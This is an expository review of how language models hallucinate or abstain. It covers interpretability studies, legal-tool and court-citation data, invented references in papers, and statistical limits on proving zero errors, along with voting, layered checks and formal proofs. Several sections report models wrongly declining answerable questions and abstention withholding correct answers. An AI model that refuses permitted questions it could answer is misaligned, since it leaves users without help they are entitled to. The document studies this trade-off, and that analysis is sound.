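*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traces features, which are patterns of internal activity with a recognisable meaning, to examine how Claude 3.5 Haiku either answers a question or declines. Features for declining were active by default, and features for familiar names suppressed them. When asked which sport each person plays, the model answered basketball for Michael Jordan but declined to answer for Michael Batkin, an invented person. When the researchers artificially activated the features for a known answer, the model made up a sport for Batkin.

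The same thing can happen without any intervention. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a well-known one that he did not write. His name was apparently familiar enough to suppress the default of declining to answer, even though the model could not recall his papers. This would explain why models sometimes confabulate about somewhat familiar people but decline questions about completely unfamiliar ones.

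Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for a similar mechanism in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used some questions that had an answer and some that could not be answered from the information available. Just before the model produced its first token, they took the highest raw score of any token that would begin an answer and subtracted the highest raw score of any token that would begin an abstention. A positive difference means the model favours answering. The sign of this difference matched whether the model then answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

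This difference distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.811, so the models had useful information about which questions to decline. They still favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable ones. Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision to typically about 5% of a model's components. Those that favour answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that favour abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the outcome.

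Strengthening the abstaining components reduced the share of unanswerable questions that the model wrongly answered from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised the share of answerable questions on which it wrongly abstained from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even extreme strengthening did not eliminate wrongful answers. A small classifier that used the same components as input chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than the model itself, and wrongly abstained on 12.7% of answerable questions. Much of the helpfulness lost to abstention therefore seems to result from the model's poor use of information it already has.

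The paper's subtitle is about why models hallucinate instead of abstaining, but these models also declined about a third of the questions they could have answered. The study covers only questions without an available answer. A model that is confidently wrong about an ordinary fact may have no internal signal to override.

### The cost to users

Wei Xing, a researcher at the University of Sheffield, predicted in 2025 that people would quickly abandon ChatGPT if it declined even 30% of their questions. This is plausible, but it isn't a measurement of what users do. The highest abstention rates in these experiments also come from deliberately hard questions, so rates for everyday requests would probably be far lower.

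Even when abstention is rare, it can withhold more correct answers than wrong ones. Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, had eleven models list the information needed to answer a question, rate their confidence in each item, and answer only if their average confidence was at least 90%. On 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, wrong answers fell from 13.1% to 8.9%, and the models still answered 87.6% of the questions. But Şenol classes 69% of the abstentions as lost value. The models gave up about 68 correct answers each to avoid about 34 errors, which is worthwhile only if an error does at least twice as much harm as a correct answer does good.

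That break-even penalty of 2 is much higher than the 0.2 to 0.5 for the consistency check on SimpleQA. This is probably mainly because these models already answered 87% of the questions correctly, so there were fewer errors to catch. Declining questions at random would have withheld almost seven correct answers for each error avoided. As models improve, each abstention is more likely to withhold a correct answer, unless their confidence scores improve too.

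Whether that loss of helpfulness is acceptable depends on the task. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. Şenol compares an abstaining model to a doctor who refers a patient to a specialist. This comparison works if the user has someone else to ask. A refusal, like a wrong answer, may harm a person who needs to know whether two medicines are safe together and has no pharmacist to call.

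An assistant can often avoid the choice by saying less. If it doesn't know the date of Adam Kalai's birthday, it might still know that the birthday is in autumn, and can say that. It can also answer only the parts of a request that it is sure about. Reading (c) also allows it to give an uncertain answer if it marks the answer as unverified. A warning on every sentence would satisfy reading (c) too, but it wouldn't help the user decide which claims to check.

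Hedging also works only if people pay attention to it. Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested this in 2024 with 404 people who answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but…", participants agreed with the system less often and gave more correct answers themselves. The phrases reduced their reliance on wrong answers but did not eliminate it. Kalai and colleagues also warn that some users ignore signs of low confidence, and they think it is better in many applications to withhold low-confidence answers. The 2024 experiment measured reliance within a single session, so it can't show whether people would keep using an assistant that often hedges or declines.

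## Errors observed in law, research, news and medicine

The errors found in court filings and published papers come from real work and sometimes cause harm, whereas researchers choose test questions, often because they are hard. Errors from real work also show which confabulations get past the people who use these systems. But a hundred invented citations could come from a thousand AI-drafted briefs or from a million, so a list of errors doesn't give an error rate unless somebody has also counted the correct outputs, which nobody has done for most uses.

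### Legal research tools advertised as hallucination-free

In 2023 and 2024, companies selling AI research tools to lawyers made claims close to reading (c) of the zero target. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Casetext wrote that its assistant, CoCounsel, does not make up facts. The tools retrieved material from legal databases. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, and compared them with GPT-4.

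The researchers wrote more than 200 legal questions and registered them before the test, so they couldn't drop awkward ones after seeing the answers. Some were ordinary research questions, some depended on the jurisdiction or date, and some rested on a false premise. The researchers graded every answer by hand for whether it was correct and whether the cited sources supported it. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained false information or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. Refusals and answers without proper citations counted as incomplete.

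Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and hallucinated on about 17%. Westlaw's tool answered 42% accurately and hallucinated on about 33%. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated no more often than Lexis+ AI, but gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions. Excluding incomplete answers, about 21% of the answers from Lexis+ AI were hallucinated, compared with more than 40% for each of the other two tools, both from Thomson Reuters. GPT-4, a general chatbot, hallucinated more often than any of the three legal tools.

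Thomson Reuters objected that the first version of the study tested Ask Practical Law AI, which the company did not intend for general case-law research. Magesh and colleagues added the Westlaw tool in June 2024. The company also said its own tests showed about 90% accuracy on the kinds of questions its customers ask. Its objection to the measured error rate is fair, since the study included trick questions, but even a handful of errors would refute a claim to have eliminated hallucination.

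LexisNexis replied that its promise covered only the linked citations. In one preliminary trial, Lexis+ AI described the "undue burden" test for abortion laws from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* as current law, although the Supreme Court had overruled *Casey* in 2022. A link to *Casey* would still open a genuine opinion, so an answer can satisfy the promise about citations and still misstate the law.

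These figures are out of date because they describe products from the first half of 2024, but people still quote them as current. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) gives the 17–33% range in the present tense, citing the 2025 journal version. The more recent evidence is individual cases. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, describes *United States v. Farris*, a 2026 appeal in which a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, by then a Thomson Reuters product. The court warned that the risk of errors remains even with tools from trusted providers. A single case can show that the risk persists, but not how large it is.

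### Invented citations in court

The best-known early case is *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in 2023. Two lawyers filed a brief that cited at least six nonexistent decisions. When the other side challenged the citations, the lawyers produced copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also generated.

The legal researcher Damien Charlotin has collected decisions of this kind from around the world since April 2025 in a database called *AI Hallucination Cases*. It held 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026 and 2,184 on 10 October. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), an interview with Charlotin, reports that it had reached 2,334 by 23 November. Published totals differ partly because the database grows by several cases a day.

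Charlotin's tracker lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, usually a fake citation. He also includes some decisions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed, which he describes as a judgement call. He doesn't try to track every fake citation or every use of AI in court. Other trackers use different criteria. For example, Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, combines suspected and confirmed cases in a British total of 100.

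A filing enters the database only if someone notices the error, a court comments on it, and Charlotin finds the decision. He relies on referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, and says his coverage of the United States is particularly strong because court information there is easier to get. So the US share, 1,492 of the 2,184 cases in October, doesn't show that American lawyers are unusually careless.

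In Vaquill's count from the database's October download, 885 of the US entries involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The download contains little information about which systems fail, because only 117 of the lawyer entries include the name of a tool. About 57 of these list ChatGPT or a GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 list a product sold to lawyers. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) likewise reported that the people caught were most often using chatbots, but this may be because chatbots have many more users.

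The number of cases appears to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin attributes this largely to better models and tools, and thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered.

Some of the decline will probably disappear as he finds more decisions. The total rose by 150 between 10 October and 23 November, but the database then held only 117 cases from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were older decisions. The long-term increase is also large, with the quarterly figures adding up to 1,390 cases for 2026, compared with 944 for all earlier years combined. Among US lawyers, Vaquill counted 14 cases in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to the October download.

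### Invented references in research papers

Scientific papers offer better data, because researchers can count all the references as well as the invented ones. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in three preprint archives (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and PubMed Central, a collection of published biomedical articles.

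They looked up each title in two large databases of academic work, which matched 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed items that were not academic references, such as web pages, and cleaned up badly extracted titles. This left 1.54% unmatched, and a Google Scholar search resolved some of those.

An unmatched reference isn't necessarily invented, since it may be misspelled or come from an obscure journal. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the years before ChatGPT as a baseline. The unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose, and they attribute the excess to language models. By August 2025, the excess was:

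| Source | Excess unmatched references | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four collections would have gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. This method can't identify which references are fake. If something else has made references harder to match since 2022, the method would wrongly attribute that effect to AI too. But papers whose abstracts show more signs of AI writing also have more unmatched references, which supports attributing the increase to AI.

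The estimate may well be too low, because an invented reference passes Zhao and colleagues' check once enough authors have copied it. They accept a reference if Google Scholar shows that several papers have cited a work with the same title, and they found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that correspond to no real publication but appear in other papers' reference lists.

Most of the increase is spread across many authors rather than concentrated among a few careless ones. The share of arXiv papers with some unmatched references, but no more than 10%, grew by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched grew by only 0.1 points. This suggests that authors accept batches of mostly genuine suggestions without looking up each one. Existing checks miss most invented references. An estimated 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv get past its moderators. Zhao and colleagues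 traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions, which still contained 85.3% of the invented references.

Counts from computer science conferences are much smaller. Zhao and colleagues cite a report by GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software, of more than 50 hallucinations in papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and another 100 in papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. Yusuke Sakai and colleagues identified about 300 papers with invented references at conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics. These searches identify particular papers, so their authors can dispute the findings, but they cover only a few venues where AI use is especially common.

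### Newer models on the same prompts

Zhao and colleagues saw no sign of a plateau, but their data end in 2025. Queen and Zou repeated an early experiment on invented references in *The shelf life of LLM findings* (2026). In the original 2023 experiment, William Walters and Esther Wilder asked ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews, and 55% of the works it cited did not exist. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented references, though some other models still invented them.

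That experiment was one of 50 widely cited findings that Queen and Zou retested on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend across the models' release dates and estimated how much of the original effect remained by the end of September 2026. They called a finding expired if a fifth or less of the effect remained. By this test, 22 had expired, 17 had weakened, eight persisted and three had grown stronger.

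The finding about references could be labelled "expired" while models still invented 11% of references (a fifth of 55%). The label also describes the trend across models, and an individual model can do much worse. The remaining rate looks far lower than 11% for the newest models. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, interprets the results as showing that frontier models are at or near zero.

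Other kinds of confabulation have faded more slowly. Queen and Zou list invented software package names and hallucinations in niche subjects among the findings that have weakened but not expired. The difference may arise because models now look up references or have learned to be careful with them, neither of which would necessarily help with an obscure fact.

A Russian press report, Губайловский (2026), *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, puts the average life of an effect at about 16 months from first publication, but also reports that about 60% of the described weaknesses were still noticeable after two years. Both figures can be true if the average covers only the effects that disappeared. The average therefore doesn't predict how long any particular weakness will last, and a newly reported one may last much longer than 16 months.

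Academic publishing makes the weaknesses of old models look current. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared language models and found that the median age of the tested model was 474 days when the work appeared online. Of the publications from 2026, 69% evaluated a model that was at least a year old. Turner gives the example of an April 2026 paper that compared doctoral students with "generative AI" but tested only GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

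### News answers and clinical notes

News questions are difficult for AI assistants because the right answers change. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The journalists graded about 3,000 answers, collected in May and June 2025, and found at least one significant problem in 45%, serious problems with sources in 31%, and major problems with accuracy in 20%.

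The most quoted figure, 45%, includes missing context and poor attribution, so it is not a confabulation rate. The 20% figure also includes outdated answers as well as those with invented details. For example, ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope after his death, an outdated claim that an assistant could have avoided by checking the date of its source. The study tested consumer versions of the assistants, and their developers have since replaced the underlying models.

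In medicine, AI tools now draft notes from recorded consultations, so the notes can be checked against the recordings. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (2025), Elham Asgari and colleagues had doctors check 450 notes that a language model had generated from consultation transcripts. The doctors judged that 1.47% of the 12,999 sentences in the notes were hallucinated, and that 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts should have been covered but were left out. These figures come from 18 experiments with different prompts and procedures, not from routine care.

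These two percentages have different denominators, and the gap between the counts is larger, with about 190 hallucinated sentences and about 1,700 omissions. The doctors classed 44% of the hallucinations and 17% of the omissions as major, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. For every five notes, there were about one major hallucination and three major omissions, so a system that never hallucinated would still have made most of the major errors.

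### Why incidents can increase while error rates fall

The number of invented references that reach print depends on how many references people take from AI, what share of those are invented, and what share of the invented ones the authors fail to catch. Suppose these change as follows:

| | References taken from AI | Invented | Missed by authors | Invented references in print |
|---|---|---|---|---|
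| At first | 1 million | 20% | 10% | 20,000 |
| Better model, more use | 5 million | 5% | 10% | 25,000 |
| Much better model, less checking | 5 million | 1% | 50% | 25,000 |

In the last row, the model invents references at a twentieth of the original rate, yet more of them appear in print. The numbers are hypothetical, but AI use has certainly grown. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. This report has no comparable figures for how often people check AI output. People might naturally check less as they see fewer mistakes. Zhao and colleagues found that arXiv authors who cited invented references tended to be less experienced, with 62% fewer earlier papers than similar authors.

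People also don't all switch to the newest model. If 90% of references came from a model that invented 0.1% of them and 10% came from an older one that invented 20%, the overall rate would be about 2.1%, and the older model would account for 96% of the invented references. An accurate test of the newest model would then find almost no invented references, while editors and judges would still see many.

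Today's incidents also partly reflect last year's models, because a court may rule on a filing months after a lawyer wrote it, and a paper may spend a year in review. Better detection can raise the count even if the number of errors stays the same. Charlotin has built an automated reference checker from his database, and every lawyer who runs such a tool on an opponent's brief makes a recorded case more likely.

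Falling counts are just as hard to interpret. Better models probably explain much of the decline in court cases during 2026, but fake citations are also the easiest errors to find, because anyone can look up whether a case exists. Zhao and colleagues consider citing a real source for a claim it doesn't make both more common and harder to detect. With web search, GPT-5.2 likewise produced few faulty references on HalluHard but many claims that went beyond their sources. A lawyer who checks only that each case exists would miss these errors, and so would a database that relies on courts to notice them.

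## Repeated trials and systems built to make no errors

A controlled test gives better evidence than a list of reported errors, because an evaluator chooses the questions and checks every answer. But a system that makes no errors on the test could still have a small error rate.

### What a clean test can prove

Suppose a system has the same probability p of an error on every question, and its errors on different questions are independent. The chance that it answers n questions without an error is then (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the highest error rate compatible with a clean result is the one that would produce such a result only 5% of the time:

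(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. It therefore takes about 30,000 trials without an error to show that an error rate is below 1 in 10,000, or about 47,000 trials if the system makes one error. A perfect record on the 120 tasks of Artificial Analysis' legal benchmark would show only that the system fails on fewer than about 2.5% of such tasks.

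A system has to be much better than the target to pass reliably. If its true error rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, it would get through 30,000 questions without an error only 5% of the time. For a 90% chance of passing, its true rate would have to be about 1 in 285,000.

The calculation also assumes a perfect grader and test questions like those users will ask. A grader that catches 68% of confabulations, as GPT-5 did on the FACTS responses, would weaken the bound from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 6,800. Thirty thousand clean answers about insurance contracts are weak evidence of how the model handles medical notes, and a new version of the model needs a new test. Conformal thresholds also depend on a test sample, so they have similar limits.

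Safety engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a control system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for an average of about ten billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Repairing each fault and extrapolating from the improvement doesn't help much either. For one program, they calculated that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

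In 1993, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini also wrote about the limits of demonstrating ultra-high dependability. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* cites them and notes that the international safety standard IEC 61508 accepts that such reliability is hard to demonstrate by statistical testing. NASA concluded that developers of life-critical systems have to use formal methods, meaning mathematical proof that a design meets its specification.

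The argument is weaker for language models, because most uses don't require a failure rate as low as one in a billion and many copies can answer questions at once. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with one input a day, tested at ten inputs a second, would need 1.3 years of testing to reach the same target. The main obstacle for language models is grading. The two students who checked HalluHard's judge took about ten hours to label 120 claims, and at that pace 30,000 claims would take 2,500 hours.

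### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

A low error rate on single questions can become a high one when a user needs every answer to be right. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this with tasks that most people find easy. Their benchmark, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026, has 544 prompts, grouped into 136 families of four closely related ones. In one prompt, the model is given a picture and has to say how many of the coffee mugs at the front have no steam rising from them.

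The benchmark reports three main scores. Pass@1 is the share of single attempts that succeed. Family pass@4 measures what a model can do when it gets several tries. Family pass⁴ gives credit for a family of related prompts only if every run of every prompt succeeds.

The top five of the 18 models scored 96% to 98% on pass@1 and 100% on family pass@4, but only 80.5% to 92.4% on family pass⁴. They could do these tasks, but not every time. If each attempt had an independent 97% chance of success, four in a row would succeed 89% of the time, and sixteen in a row 61%.

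These figures count all errors, not just confabulations. Visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers, and miscounting mugs, for example, does not involve inventing a fact. The benchmark also overstates how often models fail on easy questions in general, because each family starts from a prompt that at least one of five earlier models had failed at least once in four tries. Even a perfect score would show only that a model fails on fewer than about 2.2% of such families (3/136, by the rule of three).

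### Testing every case up to a given size

An evaluator who can test every possible input doesn't need to estimate anything. In *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, Sato (2026) used this idea to define the Zero-Error Horizon. The evaluator fixes the model, the task and the prompt, and has the model always pick the most likely token. The horizon is the largest n for which the model solves every problem of size n or smaller.

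For multiplication, the size is the larger of the two numbers. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, correctly multiplied every pair of numbers up to 126, which is 15,876 products. It then gave 10,314 for 127 × 82, when the answer is 10,414. Its other horizons were much shorter:

| Task | Horizon | First failure |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 126 | 127 × 82 |
| Whether a string of brackets balances | 10 characters | accepted an unbalanced string of 11 |
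| Whether a string has an odd number of 1s | 4 digits | called the number of 1s in 11000 odd |
| Fewest colours for a network in which linked points must differ | 4 points | gave 3 instead of 2 for a network of 5 points |

OpenAI has replaced GPT-5.2 several times since, so these failures are history. They are also slips in calculation, with no invented facts.

The measure is still useful because it shows differences that average accuracy can miss. Two versions of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model, both correctly answered 98.6% of multiplications up to 99 × 99, but one had a horizon of 33 and the other 42. A horizon also comes with a specific counterexample that anyone can check.

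Within its horizon, a model meets reading (a) of the zero target (no confabulation on any possible input), but only for a short list of inputs and one prompt. The horizon of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model varied from 26 to 43 depending on how Sato worded the multiplication prompt. The number of cases to check also grows quickly. Checking every product up to 9,999 × 9,999 would take about 100 million prompts, and nobody could list every question about a medical record. A calculator would remove the limit on multiplication, but Sato points out that a model may not call it when the numbers look small.

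### Repeated runs and voting judges

If a model is sometimes right, running it several times and selecting the best answer may be cheaper than improving it. Rautenberg and Schippkus (2026), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs*, analysed a version of this for tasks with a fixed input and one correct answer, such as finding the sixth word in a sentence:

1. Run the same prompt N times, each time in a fresh context.
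2. Have a judge model accept or reject each answer.
3. Have the judge vote K more times on each accepted answer, and keep the answers that win a majority.
4. Pick one of the remaining answers at random.

If a single run is right with probability p, the chance that all N runs are wrong is (1 − p)ᴺ, which shrinks quickly. But this guarantees only that a correct answer exists somewhere among the runs. The chance of selecting a wrong one depends on the judge:

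(1 − p) × f × F / [p × s × S + (1 − p) × f × F].

s is the probability that one judge vote accepts a correct answer, and f is the probability that it accepts a wrong one. S and F are the corresponding probabilities for the majority of K votes. The number of runs, N, does not appear in the formula, so more runs make the system more likely to answer but do not make its answers less likely to be wrong, whereas more judge votes reduce the errors.

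In the hardest of the three tasks, the model was right 33% of the time. With a judge that labels 75% of answers correctly, the formula gives an 18% chance of selecting a wrong answer after one extra vote and 0.8% after 17. The experimental results matched the formula closely. "I don't know" also counted as a hallucination, although the prompt invited that reply, so not all of the failures were confabulations.

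These experiments used simulated judges instead of language models. A program randomly flipped 25% of the correct labels, so the votes were independent by design. The guarantee holds if votes are independent, but the experiments don't show that real judges vote independently.

### When voters share errors

Suppose three voters answer a yes/no question, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. This is the sum of the probability that exactly two voters are wrong (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.7%) and the probability that all three are wrong (0.1³ = 0.1%).

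Now suppose that 2% of questions contain a trap that makes every voter wrong. To keep the average at 10%, each voter is independently wrong on 8.2% of the other questions:

| Voters | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, with 2% traps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 2.5% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 2.0% |

Eleven voters cut the error rate by a factor of more than 300 when their errors are independent, but only by a factor of five with the traps. Adding more voters cannot bring the rate below 2% in that case.

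Runs of the same model share errors in this way even though nothing connects one run to another. Each question has its own probability of a wrong answer, and on some questions a wrong answer is the most likely one. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) shows that the accuracy of voting therefore converges to the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is correct. It also gives the number of independent votes that N correlated ones are worth:

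N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between votes. The traps in the example correspond to a ρ of only about 0.18. The paper measured values from 0.53 to 0.97. At 0.53, eleven votes are worth about 1.7 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 1.9. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a short proof of the same limit, showing that the variance of the vote never shrinks to zero if the correlation stays positive.

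Voting among different models has limited benefit because they often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of multiple-choice questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more agreement on wrong answers among models from the same developer and among more accurate models, so better models may gain less from voting.

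Choosing models for their differences reduces errors somewhat. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups chosen this way gave fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable groups on all ten benchmarks. The largest reduction was 4.3 wrong answers per 100 questions, on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test. On that test, the chosen groups also gave 1.2 fewer correct answers per 100 questions and left 5.5 more unanswered, so much of the reduction came from not answering.

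Multiple-choice tests probably exaggerate how often wrong answers agree, because they offer only a few wrong answers to choose from. When asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates, so a system that required two matching answers would have abstained. Voting works well against arbitrary errors like these, but badly against a misconception that the model repeats.

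Engineers found the same weakness in conventional software. If three separately written programs each fail on one input in a million, a majority vote among them fails on about three inputs in a trillion when their failures are independent, but on one in a million when they always fail together. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that the versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. If shared failures occur once in ten million hours, even a century of testing will most likely find none.

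### A million steps without an error

The most impressive result from voting so far is in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), where a system called MAKER solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and one wrong move spoils it.

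MAKER splits the task into single moves. For each move, a fresh call to GPT-4.1 mini receives the disk positions, the previous move and a strategy that determines the next move. The system repeats the call until one answer is k votes ahead of every other answer. It discards badly formatted or overly long responses because these tended to contain more errors.

If the correct answer has probability p on each call and competes with a single wrong one, the chance that it wins the vote is

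1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

For the whole puzzle to succeed, this has to happen 1,048,575 times in a row. With one error per thousand calls, the results are:

| Required lead | Chance of a wrong move after voting | Chance of solving the whole puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote (no error correction) | 1 in 1,000 | practically zero |
| 2 votes | about 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 votes | about 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

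Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three, and the system made every move correctly.

Shared errors still appeared. In a trial on 10,000 random steps, the model got no step wrong in both of two separate runs. In the full puzzle, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than would be expected if errors were independent, especially before the system discarded suspicious responses. Step 10,241 needed 18 votes. In the wrong answers printed for that step, the model mistook the bottom disk on one peg for the top one. The smaller trial could not have ruled out such steps, because finding no shared errors in 10,000 steps is compatible with a shared error rate of 3 in 10,000, or about 300 steps in the full puzzle.

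*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) describes the result as "zero observed errors", which is more careful than the wording of its title. One success doesn't establish how often the system would succeed again. If we count the whole puzzle as a single trial, the 95% upper confidence bound on the system's failure rate is 95%. The formula predicts a far lower rate, but that prediction holds only if errors are close enough to independent.

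The method also needs the correct answer to be more likely than any wrong one at every step. The supplied strategy made this possible, but if it had been flawed, the system would have followed it through a million wrong moves. The condition fails for a birthday that the model never saw, because splitting the question into smaller steps doesn't supply the missing date. MAKER therefore shows that a system can carry out a long, fully specified procedure without error, but not that it can answer factual questions without error. In a preliminary experiment, agents also had to decide for themselves how to split up multiplications. One version of the system solved all the five-digit problems and 95% of the six-digit ones.

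### Layers of checks

Business systems usually combine several kinds of check. Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026) describe one such design, HALO, in *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*. HALO comes from their employer, FlowX.AI, which sells AI software to companies. It retrieves approved documents, restricts the steps the software can take, and checks each output with a judge model and text matching. It abstains if the evidence is weak, logs every step, and monitors quality over time.

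The zero in the title refers to reading (c), in which no unsupported claim reaches the user unmarked. Răduță and colleagues accept that the model will make errors and that some will get through. They calculate the share that gets through by multiplying the shares that each layer misses, so two checks that each miss 10% of confabulations would let through 1%. This holds only if the misses are independent. If both checks miss the same confabulations, 10% get through. Text matching is a sensible second check because it doesn't use a language model and so is less likely to share the judge's mistakes.

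The paper's example of an insurer that cuts its hallucination rate from 28% to 8% is hypothetical. The experiment tested only the matching check and the judge, in a simplified version of the product. It used 2,700 responses from older models, and 34.9% of those responses contained a hallucination. The matching check looked for each value in the source, allowing for small differences in format, and verified that the arithmetic was consistent.

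Withholding the half of the responses with the lowest matching scores reduced the share of released responses that contained a hallucination from 34.9% to 24.0%. At the stricter threshold that Răduță and colleagues calibrated, the check flagged 84.2% of the hallucinated responses, but only 41.5% of the responses it flagged contained a hallucination. At these rates, the system would release about 790 of the 2,700 responses, and about 19% of those would contain a hallucination.

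Matching worked much better on text generated from structured records than on summaries or answers to questions. The judge models separated good from bad responses far better than matching did, with an AUROC of about 0.84 compared with 0.64. Averaging the two scores did not improve on the judge alone, though a better rule for combining layers might help. Nobody has yet measured the error rate of all six layers together, so "by construction" describes only the aim of the design.

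### Answers made only of quotations

In a stricter design, the model only selects passages by document and position, and ordinary software copies them to the screen. If the copying software works, every sentence the user sees is in the source, however unreliable the model is. A system that only quotes can therefore meet reading (c), even if the model's errors are not independent.

The guarantee is only that the words are authentic. An authentic passage can still mislead, for example if the system leaves out the next sentence, which states an exception. It may also be outdated, like *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, or wrong, like the Apollo note that puts the splashdown in the Atlantic. The system could also select a passage that doesn't answer the question, and the user might take it as an answer.

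The system would also handle fewer requests. Given an annual report with revenue of £40 million one year and £80 million the next, it could show both figures but couldn't state that revenue doubled unless the report included that statement. It also couldn't combine information from two documents in one sentence or explain a clause in plain language. These limits may be acceptable for someone looking up a contract term, but not for most of what people ask assistants to do.

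Letting the model write freely and then rejecting any value that does not appear word for word in the source is a much weaker design, though a developer might try it to avoid this loss. When Răduță and colleagues tested such a check as a baseline, it caught 86.5% of the hallucinated responses, but about 60% of the responses it flagged were sound. When it withheld half of all responses, 25% of the rest still contained a hallucination.

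### Proofs checked by computer

Mathematics allows a much stronger check. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, an author writes definitions, a theorem and a proof. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the rules of logic and earlier results, and rejects the proof if any step is wrong.

Unlike a vote, this check works even when the model's errors aren't independent. If a thousand attempts all contain the same mistake, the kernel will reject them all. The model can also be wrong most of the time, because it needs to find only one valid proof. Until it does, the system can abstain, as with the undecidable questions discussed earlier.

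The guarantee depends on the kernel, the axioms, and the file having no placeholders for missing steps. These are much smaller assumptions than the reliability of a language model, and people can inspect them. The larger risk is that the formal statement differs from what its author meant. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 in the natural numbers gives 0, because the natural numbers include no negative numbers. A theorem that uses this subtraction may be correct but differ in meaning from the textbook version. A statement can also be true only because nothing meets its conditions. For example, "Every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square" has a valid proof because no such prime exists.

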